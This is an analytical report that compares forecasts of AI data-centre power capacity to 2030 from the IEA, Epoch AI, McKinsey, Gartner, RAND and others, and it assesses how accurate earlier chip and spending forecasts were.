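Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) provides some of the data for such a sum. Epoch uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's IT power, which covers the computing hardware but not the cooling. Total facility power is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power. Epoch includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, which excludes most announced projects.

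The five largest planned sites on the list will have 9.1 GW of IT power, or 11 to 13 GW of facility power, when complete in 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI says its database covered about 44 per cent of global AI computing capacity in September, so a world forecast also needs an estimate for the sites it does not track.

Projected capacity depends on when data centres are finished as well as how large they are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, gave September 2027 as the completion date for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch now expects the second quarter of 2028, about eight months later, though Microsoft's plans for the site may also have changed. An eight-month delay at every site would leave total capacity at any date 46 per cent below plan if capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, or 20 per cent below if it was growing 1.4-fold.

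### Why announcements overstate what companies build

In Texas, requests to connect large loads to the grid rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Data centres made up about three-quarters of the earlier figure. The state's record demand is 85 GW.

Requesting a grid connection costs little compared with building a data centre, so a developer can join the queue before finding a customer. Fermi America's proposed 17 GW data centre in Amarillo, for example, still had no tenant in April, according to Energy Central. Many grid operators now ask for larger deposits and stronger evidence that a project is ready.

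The national pipeline is also much larger than a year's construction. In August the research firm BloombergNEF estimated that a state audit of Texas projects had put 49.8 GW at risk, about 20 per cent of the US pipeline, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. That puts the whole pipeline at about 250 GW. In March Patel expected companies to add about 20 GW in the United States this year. At that pace, building the whole pipeline would take more than 12 years.

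Counts of the same planned projects can also differ widely. The IEA's April report found over 100 GW of gas plants planned to supply data centres on site, all but about 13 GW of it in the United States. Two months later, *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation by the IEA's Kauf (2026), put the US total at 47 GW.

Even a finished data centre may use much less power than its announced capacity. Large cloud sites studied by the Electric Power Research Institute drew an average of 75 per cent of their grid-connected capacity, and smaller shared sites drew 57 per cent. Some of the gap comes from idle time and some from spare capacity for future servers. Forecasts that convert all announced capacity into accelerators will therefore overstate the number installed.

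### How long the equipment takes

The IEA gives these lead times:

| Requirement | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–2 years |
| New chip factory | about 2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |

A developer who orders a large gas turbine today, or joins a five-year connection queue, will get power in late 2031. Much of the capacity running in 2030 will therefore depend on connections and turbines that developers have already secured, unless they find a faster way to get power. Some connections also depend on new transmission lines, which the IEA lists as a separate bottleneck. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

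The IEA's case for slower growth rests on shortages of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as electricity. Its 2026 report cites analysts who think current HBM production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The IEA concludes that these shortages together make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, and in its central projection data centres' electricity use only doubles by 2030. It thinks growth could be faster after that, once suppliers have expanded.

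### Can data centres generate their own power?

Patel thinks electricity will stop being a major bottleneck within a couple of years, because generators have much simpler supply chains than chips. Only three companies make the large combined-cycle gas turbines that generate power most efficiently, but SemiAnalysis tracks 16 suppliers of gas-fired equipment. Data-centre owners can also use converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. The cloud company Nebius is running ship engines at a New Jersey site for Microsoft.

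The higher cost of on-site gas power is unlikely to prevent its use in AI data centres. An H100 and its share of the facility draw about 1.4 kilowatts. At $60 per megawatt-hour, among the lowest prices that large industrial users pay in the United States, this electricity costs about 8 cents an hour. The IEA estimates that reliable on-site gas power costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour if each turbine is available 85 per cent of the time, which would raise the hourly cost to 25–31 cents. The increase would add at most 16 per cent to Patel's figure of $1.40 an hour for deploying an H100.

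The volume of on-site power is much less certain. The IEA projects that 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation could supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Because turbines need maintenance and sometimes fail, a 1 GW data centre without a grid connection needs 1.3–1.7 GW of turbine capacity. The projected plants could therefore serve only 9–20 GW of demand. The IEA expects on-site projects to cover 6–13 per cent of growth in US data-centre capacity. Patel expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to have its own generation, and thinks the various generation technologies together will supply hundreds of gigawatts.

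Construction so far fits the IEA's range better. The agency used satellite images to follow 63 planned plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW. Developers had begun work on just over 10 per cent of that capacity by February 2025 and 25 per cent a year later, so they started about a sixth of the remaining capacity in that year. If they keep starting a sixth of what remains each year, work will have begun on about 28 GW by early 2029, leaving nearly two years to finish it by the end of 2030. Developers may abandon some of those plants, but they have also proposed many others outside the sample.

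Manufacturers' plans are also hard to reconcile with Patel's figure. The leading turbine makers can produce 50–60 GW a year for all buyers worldwide, or 200–240 GW between 2027 and 2030. After years of weak orders, they are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova plans to increase output from 20 GW a year in mid-2026 to 24 GW by 2028, while Siemens Energy aims for 30 GW by 2028–2030. Some alternative suppliers are still small. Bloom Energy plans to reach 2 GW a year of fuel cells in 2026, and Boom Supersonic 2 GW of turbines by 2028. For data centres to get hundreds of gigawatts by 2030, they would have to outbid utilities for most large turbines, or the smaller suppliers would have to grow far beyond these plans.

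Patel also argues that the existing US grid could supply more power. Utilities size it for the hottest days of the year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Patel estimates that enough batteries and backup plants to cover those peaks would free about 20 per cent of the grid, or 200 GW, for data centres. The slower supply-based projections imply about 300 GW of AI facility power worldwide at the end of 2030, roughly 250 GW more than the chips sold by the end of this year need. This spare US capacity could in principle cover most of that increase. Patel concedes that the regulation would not be easy, but the IEA recommends a similar approach, in which data centres are connected faster if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

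Patel's forecasts count only the power used by IT equipment. The theoretical ceiling of 200 GW a year set by EUV machines would therefore require 240–260 GW of electricity supply, plus reserves for maintenance and breakdowns. Power needs may also be higher than the usual estimate of twice the chip power. An Epoch AI estimate multiplies chip power by 2.5, which puts the requirement for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 30 GW. With that multiplier, the 33 million H100e that manufacturers may deliver this year would need about 39 GW instead of 31 GW.

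Patel is more worried about labour, which he calls a "humongous constraint". About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, so building 100 GW at once in the same way would take more than 400,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, according to Patel's interviewer. Patel expects builders to reduce the work on site by having Asian factories assemble whole rows of servers with their wiring and cooling, but he doesn't estimate how many workers this would save.

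### Are sites already running late?

In March Patel said that construction delays had affected Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and had kept some providers from delivering all the capacity they had promised. Microsoft's GPU contracts were later delayed, but it is unclear whether the cause was power, construction or chips.

Local opposition has become a larger risk. The IEA cites a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. The Texas audit this August is broader, applying to every data centre seeking a grid connection in the state. But developers still propose new sites faster than opponents can stop them. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide for sites of more than 100 MW in the first half of the year, despite more intervention by legislators.

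The evidence that many chips are sitting in storage for lack of power is weak. Patel reported that some AI companies were renting H100s for as much as $2.40 an hour, well above their cost. Those rents show that working capacity is scarce, but a shortage of either chips or electricity could explain them. Memory prices are better evidence. The IEA found that they rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and buyers would have less reason to pay so much if most of them already had chips they couldn't switch on. Some buyers may be stockpiling, as utilities seem to be doing with turbines. Even so, power and construction problems are probably delaying particular sites more than they are limiting the world's total computing capacity at present.

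### Do larger projects slow growth?

Long lead times could slow growth. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a company can rent $30 million of computing capacity almost immediately, but needs one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre. At $300 billion, it may depend on new chip factories, which take four to five years to build, including permits. Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in a company's computing capacity adds about a year to the lead time.

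Epoch applied its rule to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion of computing capacity, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. The rule adds slightly less than two years to the lead time for this 67-fold increase. Yet Epoch moved the date to about 2035, because the delays accumulate when investors wait for each round's results. If the first 2.2-fold increase takes one year and each later one takes longer according to the rule, reaching $1 trillion takes about ten years. Once OpenAI had grown tenfold, its capacity would be increasing only 1.5-fold a year.

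The IT power of the largest single site has shown little sign of such a slowdown so far. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. It rose from 237 MW at a Google site in August 2024 to about 1,037 MW at Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, by November 2026. The rate depends somewhat on the method, since those two points alone imply a doubling time of nearly 13 months.

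The sites planned through 2028 suggest slower growth. If the record for site capacity kept doubling every ten months from its present level, it would reach about 3,600 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site, should have 2,263 MW by then, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months. Epoch predicted such a slowdown, but the list contains only sites already under construction. The fastest builders have gone from breaking ground to 1 GW in about a year, so one of them could still start a larger site in 2027.

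More efficient chips may offset much of the slowdown in power growth. In June, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months. It expected no new record between July 2026 and October 2027, then a rapid rise to 3.7 million H100e at Meta's Hyperion site at the start of 2028. That would be 46 times the August 2024 record, close to the seven-month trend.

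Epoch's argument was about all of a company's computing capacity, so single sites are an imperfect test of it. Companies can build several sites at once and open each in stages. New Carlisle had about 300,000 H100e in June 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026, so Anthropic could use the first buildings while Amazon was still adding more. Companies also don't always wait for returns before committing more money. Alphabet, for example, has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Epoch acknowledged that lead times might lengthen only half as much as it expected.

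The world total depends more on the number of sites than on the size of the largest. Reaching 300 GW of facility power by the end of 2030 would take the equivalent of about 90 more sites the size of the completed Fairwater Wisconsin. Epoch lists only five planned sites with more than 1.5 GW of IT power.

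## What do energy agencies, consultancies and banks expect, and why do totals for 2030 differ so much?

Most large institutions expect far less AI capacity than the 300 GW implied by the slower supply-based projections. In its central forecast of April 2026, the IEA expects electricity use by all the world's data centres to rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. That equals an average draw of about 108 GW over the year for AI and all other uses. The AI Futures Project's 2025 spreadsheet reached 435 GW for AI alone.

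These two figures measure different things, and converting them to the same unit removes only part of the gap. The rest comes from disagreement about whether the industry will keep raising its yearly output after 2026.

### How the IEA reaches 950 TWh

The IEA takes forecasts of server shipments from the research firm Omdia, estimates how much power those servers will draw, and adds cooling and other overheads. In its Base Case, manufacturers ship 2.2 times as many accelerators in 2030 as in 2025. By then the servers containing them add about 20 GW a year, not counting cooling. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres, meaning sites with large numbers of these servers, more than triples to about 465 TWh, or half of the total for all data centres.

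The agency's tables also show the capacity behind this electricity:

226 GW installed × 48% capacity factor × 8,760 hours = 950 TWh

Installed capacity here means facility power, and the capacity factor is the average draw divided by that capacity. The 465 TWh used by AI-focused sites is an average draw of 53 GW. If these sites have the same capacity factor as the rest, their installed capacity is about 110 GW.

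This forecast assumes a sharp slowdown. Electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by 50 per cent in 2025, but tripling by 2030 requires growth of only about 25 per cent a year. Even the IEA's fastest scenario, the Lift-Off Case, reaches 1,008 TWh in 2030, 7 per cent above the Base Case. In the agency's 2025 report, consumption tripled by 2030 in the same scenario, but now it barely doubles because supply shortages have worsened. The scenarios diverge more by 2035, when they range from 942 to 1,637 TWh.

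The agency published its annual *World Energy Outlook* in November. Evans (2026) reported in Carbon Brief that the outlook's main scenarios had changed little since last year. This is weak evidence that the agency's projections for data centres have also changed little. Data centres will use only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, so even a large revision would barely alter scenarios that cover the whole energy system.

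The IEA's Base Case is hard to reconcile with current spending. The agency estimates that it requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030. TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend about $2.5 trillion in 2026 and 2027 alone. If three-quarters of this goes to data centres, about $2 trillion is left for 2028 to 2030, or $680 billion a year, compared with $1.15 trillion in 2027. Spending would have to fall by about 40 per cent and stay at that level, even if nobody outside the nine companies built anything. The IEA's estimate is in 2024 dollars, and higher memory prices have inflated recent budgets, but neither is likely to explain a gap this large.

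### What the consultancies and banks expect

The consulting firm McKinsey starts from demand for computing. In April 2025, its *The cost of compute* forecast that the world would need 156 GW of data-centre capacity for AI by 2030. In the underlying figures, from *Data center demands*, AI capacity grows about 3.5-fold from 44 GW in 2025, while capacity for other work grows from 38 to 64 GW over the same period. Companies add 13 GW for AI in 2025 and 31 GW in 2030.

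McKinsey gives three scenarios for 2025 through 2030. The middle one adds 125 GW to the roughly 31 GW that existed at the end of 2024, for a total of about 156 GW. Adding the same 31 GW to the growth in the other two scenarios gives their totals.

| Scenario | AI capacity added, 2025–2030 (GW) | Total in 2030 (GW) | Investment | Cost per GW added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained demand | 78 | 109 | $3.7tn | $47bn |
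| Continued momentum | 125 | 156 | $5.2tn | $42bn |
| Accelerated demand | 205 | 236 | $7.9tn | $39bn |

About 60 per cent of the $5.2 trillion pays for chips and computing hardware, which works out to $25 billion per gigawatt. Patel's estimate for a Rubin data centre leaves about $40 billion per gigawatt for hardware. At that price, the same hardware budget would equip only 78 GW, the capacity in the constrained scenario.

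McKinsey's figures may also leave out the power used by cooling and other equipment. Its 2025 total for all data centres is 82 GW, the same as the IEA's figure for IT power alone. The IEA's figure is 114 GW when cooling and other equipment are included. If McKinsey is also counting only IT power, its 156 GW for AI would require 190 to 220 GW of facility power.

McKinsey expects developers to spend most of the savings from more efficient models on more experiments and training, which would limit any fall in the need for hardware. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cut training costs about 18-fold and running costs about 36-fold compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. McKinsey's caution comes from dozens of interviews in which chief executives said they hesitated to invest as much as they could because they had little idea of future demand.

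The research firm Gartner (2026) has a higher forecast. It expects data centres to use more than 1,200 TWh in 2030 and their power demand to rise from 104 GW in 2025 to 290 GW in 2030. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) explains that the gigawatts measure peak capacity, while the terawatt-hours measure electricity used. Together, the two figures imply an average load of 47 per cent of peak capacity, almost the same as the IEA's capacity factor. Gartner has raised its 2030 total by at least 22 per cent in seven months, from 980 TWh (Gartner, 2025).

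Gartner's published shares understate AI's part in this because Gartner counts cooling separately. It expects AI servers to use 258 TWh in 2027, conventional servers 200 TWh, and cooling and other infrastructure 243 TWh. AI servers therefore account for 37 per cent of the total but 56 per cent of the electricity that servers use. If cooling keeps its share until 2030 and conventional servers keep growing by 2.4 per cent a year, AI servers would use about 570 TWh, or 73 per cent of the servers' electricity. Dividing the 290 GW of capacity in the same proportion gives AI about 210 GW.

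S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) forecasts revenue instead of power. Annual sales of AI hardware, software and rented computing rise from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030, totaling $4.8 trillion over the six years. In this forecast, inference revenue grows fivefold and overtakes training revenue in 2027. S&P analysts built these figures from interviews, financial analysts' estimates and the results of 163 vendors, then checked them against surveys of users.

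If hardware accounts for about four-fifths of the $4.5 trillion of sales from 2026 to 2030, it comes to $3.6 trillion. Dean's figure for 2027 and the one implied by Patel give a range of $27–40 billion of hardware per gigawatt, so that sum would buy 90 to 135 GW of facility power. Chips sold before 2026 need another 20 to 30 GW, which brings the total to 110 to 165 GW.

S&P Global's forecast of $946 billion in hardware sales in 2030 already looks low. TrendForce expects sales of AI servers to approach $920 billion in 2027, and S&P's category is broader, since it includes storage and networking. S&P's method may explain some of the difference. Its previous forecast drew on vendors' financial guidance, which the vendors then consistently beat, and S&P has now raised its total for the period by 25 per cent.

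Among the banks, Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies worldwide to spend $1.2 trillion on capital investments in 2027. If 50 to 65 per cent of that goes to AI servers, it would buy 15 to 29 GW at the same hardware costs. If spending then stayed at that level until 2030, the total would reach roughly 110 to 170 GW, which overlaps with McKinsey's and S&P's figures. But spending could keep growing after 2027, the only year the bank's forecast covers.

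### Forecasts for the United States

In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) estimated that AI in the United States needed about 5 GW and could need more than 50 GW by 2030 (Huq, 2025). If the country holds about 70 per cent of the world's AI capacity, roughly the share that Europe 2031 projects, 50 GW there would imply just over 70 GW worldwide.

The projection of "more than 50 GW" is already outdated and is better treated as a minimum. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts AI's current power use at tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to that of New York state. Chips sold by the end of 2026 may need about 51 GW of facility power, so the world could pass 70 GW during 2027. OpenAI's Stargate programme alone should exceed 9 GW by 2029, although only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026.

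*The AI Power Surge*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the length of the boom as its main assumption. Its three scenarios are based on earlier waves of investment: two years of growth, as in the dot-com boom; five years, as in the spread of the personal computer; or eight years or more, as in the Second Industrial Revolution. The most aggressive scenario adds 83.7 GW to demand on the US grid by 2030 and costs $2.35 trillion, which CSIS thinks US capital markets could finance. The IEA expects US data centres of every kind to add only 48 GW of capacity between 2025 and 2030.

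### The forecasts in one unit

RAND, an American research organisation, projected that AI data centres would need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. RAND's figures assume that the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially.

Enverus gives only yearly chip output, which rises from 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030. If output grows steadily, by a factor of 1.54 a year, the eight years add up to about 70 GW. But that rate implies 2.9 GW in 2025, which is too low, because the accelerators sold that year draw between 6.5 and 9.5 GW. If output instead grows from 8 GW in 2025 to 25 GW in 2030, the total is about 95 GW, including chips sold before 2025. Enverus probably means chip power, so these totals correspond to 140 and 190 GW of facility power.

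The last column of the table shows every forecast converted to facility power for AI alone. The conversions rely on the assumptions above or in earlier sections, except those for the AI Futures Project, RAND and McKinsey.

| Forecast | Published figure for 2030 | Coverage | Measure | Stock or additions | AI facility power at end of 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI | More than 50 GW | AI, United States | Power demand | Stock | More than 70 |
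| IEA | 950 TWh; 226 GW | All data centres | Electricity used; facility power | Stock | 110 |
| S&P Global | $1.2tn a year | AI, world | Revenue | Additions | 110–165 |
| McKinsey | 156 GW | AI, world | Facility or IT power | Stock | 156, or 190–220 if IT power |
| Enverus | 25 GW a year | AI, world | Probably chip power | Additions | 140–190 |
| Gartner | 290 GW | All data centres | Peak facility power | Stock | 210 |
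| Dean, extended with slower growth | 620 million H100e | AI, world | Computing capacity | Stock | 216–305 |
| Europe 2031 | 370 GW in 2031 | AI, world | Facility power | Stock | 300 |
| RAND | Up to 327 GW | AI, world | Facility power | Stock | Up to 327 |
| Dean, extended with faster growth | 1,150 million H100e | AI, world | Computing capacity | Stock | 377–530 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 435 GW | AI, world | Facility power | Stock | 435 |

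### Differences of definition

The next table converts the IEA's figure step by step into the unit that the AI Futures Project uses.

| IEA figure for 2030 | GW | 435 GW is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Average draw, all data centres | 108 | 4.0 |
| Average draw, AI-focused data centres | 53 | 8.2 |
| Installed capacity, AI-focused data centres | 110 | 4.0 |

The first correction, excluding sites that do not focus on AI, roughly doubles the gap between 108 GW and 435 GW, because those sites use about half of the electricity in the IEA's total. The second, switching from average draw to installed capacity, roughly halves the gap. The two corrections cancel, leaving the original factor of four.

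Judging by the IEA's shipment figures, 110 GW is a fair reading of its Base Case. If yearly shipments rise steadily from 6–9 GW of servers in 2025 to 20 GW in 2030, they add up to 65–75 GW over the five years. The servers already running and an allowance for cooling bring the total to about 90–115 GW. With that much capacity, AI-focused sites would draw a smaller share of it than the 75 per cent drawn by the large cloud sites that EPRI studied. At 75 per cent, 465 TWh would require only about 70 GW, and the disagreement with the supply-based forecasts would be even larger.

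Misreading other definitions can cause equally large errors. Reading Enverus's 70 GW of chips as facility power would halve its forecast, and reading its 25 GW a year as a cumulative total would understate the forecast even more. Forecasters also define "AI" capacity differently. The IEA counts whole AI sites, including their conventional servers, but leaves out accelerators at ordinary sites. Gartner counts AI servers wherever they are, and McKinsey counts the capacity that AI work needs.

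These boundaries make little difference to the estimates for 2025. The IEA's figures imply about 35 GW of AI capacity that year and Gartner's about 34 GW, while McKinsey's estimate is 44 GW. Europe 2031 starts from about 30 GW, and Epoch's chip count implies 20 to 30 GW. The institutions with the lowest totals for 2030 therefore start at least as high as the forecasters with the highest, so the gap between their 2030 totals comes from the growth they expect after 2025.

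### How long will additions keep growing?

Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in expected growth. The next table shows what has to happen after 2026 for each forecast to come true. Chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 20 GW of facility power, and the 33 million H100e that manufacturers may deliver in 2026 would need about 31 GW more. The table starts from the combined 51 GW and ignores retirements.

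| Forecast | AI total in 2030 (GW) | Average additions, 2027–2030 (GW a year) | Change in additions each year after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 110 | 15 | −27% |
| McKinsey | 156 | 26 | −6% |
| Gartner | 210 | 40 | +10% |
| Europe 2031 | 300 | 62 | +30% |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 435 | 96 | +51% |

The IEA's Base Case implies that annual additions will fall by half from this year's 31 GW. If they stayed at that level, the total would pass 110 GW before the end of 2028 and reach 175 GW in 2030.

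This conclusion does not depend much on the estimate for 2026. At the low end of the ranges for packaging and spending, this year's chips would total about 23 million H100e and need 22 GW, and additions would still have to fall to 17 GW a year to fit the IEA's Base Case. Retirements make slightly more difference. If owners scrapped every chip sold before 2026 by the end of 2030, the Base Case would leave room for additions of about 20 GW a year.

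The way sources separate AI from other data centres can't explain the difference either. In the IEA's tables, the capacity of all data centres grows by 112 GW between 2025 and 2030, an average of 22 GW a year. Even if all this growth were for AI, it would be less than this year's chips may need. The tables do match the chip count for 2025, when total capacity grew by 17 GW and the new accelerators needed 13 to 19 GW.

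Additions could fall. Chips may be waiting for electricity, and the IEA counts installed servers rather than chips sold. But a delay of a few months moves capacity from one year to the next and cannot keep a five-year total low.

The long waits for gas turbines and grid connections support the IEA's case for a slowdown in 2029 and 2030 better than the memory shortage does, because new memory factories could be running by 2029. The Base Case would be plausible if developers had secured little power beyond what they need for the next two years, but SemiAnalysis's count of about 50 GW of new data-centre capacity in 2027 suggests that they have secured more.

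To reach the highest forecast, 435 GW, additions would have to grow by about half every year, to around 160 GW of facility power in 2030. About 125 GW of that would be IT power, and making the chips for it would use more than 60 per cent of the world's EUV capacity on Patel's figures. Europe 2031's path, which adds about 90 GW in 2030, would use 35 to 40 per cent, only slightly more than AI may be using now. Manufacturing limits are therefore a much stronger reason to doubt 435 GW than 300 GW.

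The amount of computing implied by a forecast in gigawatts also depends on how efficient the chips are. Dean's slower extension has between 2 and 2.9 million H100e for each gigawatt of facility power in 2030. At those ratios, even the IEA's 110 GW would run 220 to 320 million H100e, four to six times the number that manufacturers will have sold by the end of 2026. The figure would probably be near the bottom of that range, because a fleet that grows slowly has a larger share of old chips, which do less computing per gigawatt.

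### Does demand or manufacturing set the pace?

The growth rates reflect different views of what limits the industry. RAND, Dean and Europe 2031 start from supply, while McKinsey and S&P start from demand. The IEA uses a shipment forecast, which combines supply and demand, then judges how much finance and power will hold back construction.

The supply-based view fits present conditions better. Buyers now compete for all the wafers and memory that factories produce, so a demand forecast does little to predict the next year's additions. RAND's figure of 68 GW by 2027, which probably looked high when it appeared, will be too low even if additions in 2027 only match this year's.

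Whether manufacturing will still be the main limit on growth in 2030 is less clear. The IEA points out that the largest technology companies' 2026 budgets will absorb almost all the cash they generate, so further growth depends on lenders and shareholders. Investors had already become more cautious by February. Specialist cloud companies had lost nearly all of the previous year's gains in market value, while chip manufacturers' shares kept rising. Supply-based models don't account for lenders refusing to provide money, so they could be badly wrong in a year when credit is scarce. Demand-based forecasts rely on executives and vendors who can see only a year or two ahead and have recently guessed too low.

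Recent revisions have brought the two kinds of forecast closer together. Gartner and S&P have each raised their totals by more than a fifth, while the AI Futures Project seems to have cut its own from 435 to 300 GW. The exception is the IEA, which kept its central forecast and lowered its highest one. Gartner's forecast now implies 210 GW for AI, close to the low end of the range from Dean's slower extension.

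## How accurate were forecasts made between 2022 and 2025?

Early forecasts underestimated sales of AI chips by as much as a factor of three and AI's electricity use by more than a factor of two. The most detailed forecast of computing capacity came within about 10 per cent of a later estimate for 2025, partly by luck. Forecasts for 2030 cannot be checked yet, but these results give an idea of how large the errors become after one to three years and where they come from.

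The ratios below divide the outcome by the forecast, so a ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too low.

### Sales

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has published several estimates of the world market for AI accelerators. It first projected that the market would grow by around 50 per cent a year, from about $30 billion in 2023 to more than $150 billion in 2027, according to The Next Platform. In December 2023 AMD raised the starting figure to $45 billion, the growth rate to 70 per cent and the 2027 total to $400 billion, according to Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate*. Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast* (2023) reports that the new total was more than twice AMD's projection from that August.

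The first estimate implies a market of about $68 billion in 2025 and the second about $130 billion. GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030* reports that AMD now puts the 2025 market at $200 billion. The first estimate was too low by a factor of three and the second by a factor of 1.5. Half of the first error arose because AMD had misjudged the size of the market in 2023 itself. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled that year, according to Epoch AI, so an estimate could be out of date within months.

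AMD's later figures are harder to compare because they cover different years and products. In June 2025 its chief executive, Lisa Su, forecast a market of $500 billion by 2028. In November AMD forecast more than $1 trillion by 2030, which CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share* (2025) described as double the June figure. But a $500 billion market in 2028 would reach about $1 trillion by 2030 if it grew 40 to 45 per cent a year. The November figure also included CPUs and networking chips, according to Semafor's *AMD CEO sees chip market reaching $1 trillion by 2030* (2025), so AMD may not have raised its forecast for accelerators alone.

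AMD raised its forecast in July 2026, to $1.4 trillion by 2030. Su said that the $500 billion estimate for 2028 now "looks conservative", according to Futurum Group's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026). S&P Global (2026) describes the $1.4 trillion as the market for accelerators and systems, so it may cover more than chips. If the market grows at a constant rate from $200 billion to $1.4 trillion, it will reach about $435 billion in 2027. The December 2023 forecast of $400 billion, which looked extreme at the time, would then be nearly right.

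TSMC gives investors a growth forecast for its revenue from AI chips. In April 2024 it expected growth of 50 per cent a year for five years (TSMC, 2024). In January 2025 it lowered the rate to 45 per cent, according to the Taipei Times (2025), but from a higher starting point, because AI revenue had tripled in 2024. TSMC had forecast that it would "more than double" that year. The company raised the rate to the mid-to-high 50s in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The table converts each rate into a level of revenue, counting the first from 2023 and the others from 2024.

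| Date of guidance | Growth a year | Implied AI revenue in 2028 (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 50% | 7.6 |
| January 2025 | 45% | 13 |
| January 2026 | about 57% | 18 |

TSMC's forecast for 2028 thus rose by about three-quarters in January 2025, even though the forecast growth rate fell. The true revision was probably larger, since the 2024 definition included CPUs that run AI and the current one excludes server CPUs. In October 2026 TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said the latest rate "probably will be higher", according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

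But TSMC has also been too optimistic over a single year. In January 2025 it expected its AI revenue to double that year. AI accelerators made up about 15 per cent of its revenue in 2024 and a "high-teens" percentage in 2025, when total revenue grew by 35.9 per cent. If "high-teens" means 17 to 19 per cent, AI revenue grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Export controls may explain part of the shortfall.

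The world still added 2.7 times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. One reason is that each dollar spent on TSMC's silicon and packaging bought more computing as Blackwell replaced Hopper. Another is that many of the chips sold in early 2025 came from wafers that TSMC had processed in 2024, when its AI revenue was growing faster.

In March 2024, Wall Street analysts expected Nvidia to ship more than 3 million GPUs that year. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) called this consensus "very wrong" in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, a SemiAnalysis report, but the forecast looks better in hindsight. Dean later estimated Nvidia's 2024 shipments at about 3 million H100e, and Jensen Huang's count of Hopper shipments also makes a much higher figure unlikely.

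### The trillion-dollar chip market

Most forecasts had expected the semiconductor industry to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue around 2030, according to TechInsights' *The Semiconductor Industry's Trillion-Dollar Milestone* (2026). The industry is passing that mark in 2026. Even in December 2025, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, projected 2026 sales of only $975 billion, according to DQIndia's *Global semiconductor market approaches $1 trillion in 2026*. Six months later, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) raised the projection to $1.51 trillion.

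This error is weak evidence about the number of chips. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that memory revenue would rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, while all other semiconductor revenue would rise from $589 billion to $718 billion. Memory accounts for 83 per cent of the forecast increase in total semiconductor revenue. Memory makers cannot increase their output almost fourfold in a year, so most of the increase must come from higher prices.

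If memory revenue had grown by 22 per cent, as the rest of the market is doing, the total would have been about $986 billion, almost exactly what WSTS forecast in December. The market's early arrival at $1 trillion is weak evidence that forecasts of AI capacity are too low, because it is mostly due to a memory shortage, which makes that capacity more expensive.

### Spending

The 2025 budgets that Dean listed for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta add up to $320 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, the four companies spent about $410 billion, or 28 per cent more.

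The comparison is rough. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, for example, so its $80 billion may not refer to the calendar year. But the gap is strikingly large given that these were the companies' own budgets, announced only months before they spent the money. An outside forecaster who accepted them would have been off by more than 25% before making any assumption about chips.

### Computing capacity

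Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, or 1.1 times the forecast.

Two errors partly cancelled to produce this result. Dean overestimated the stock at the end of 2024, starting from 8.5 million H100e when Epoch's later growth figures imply about 6.7 million. Dean then underestimated the additions in 2025, expecting 11 million when Epoch's figures imply about 13.3 million. Dean also subtracted about 1.5 million retired chips, which Epoch leaves in its total.

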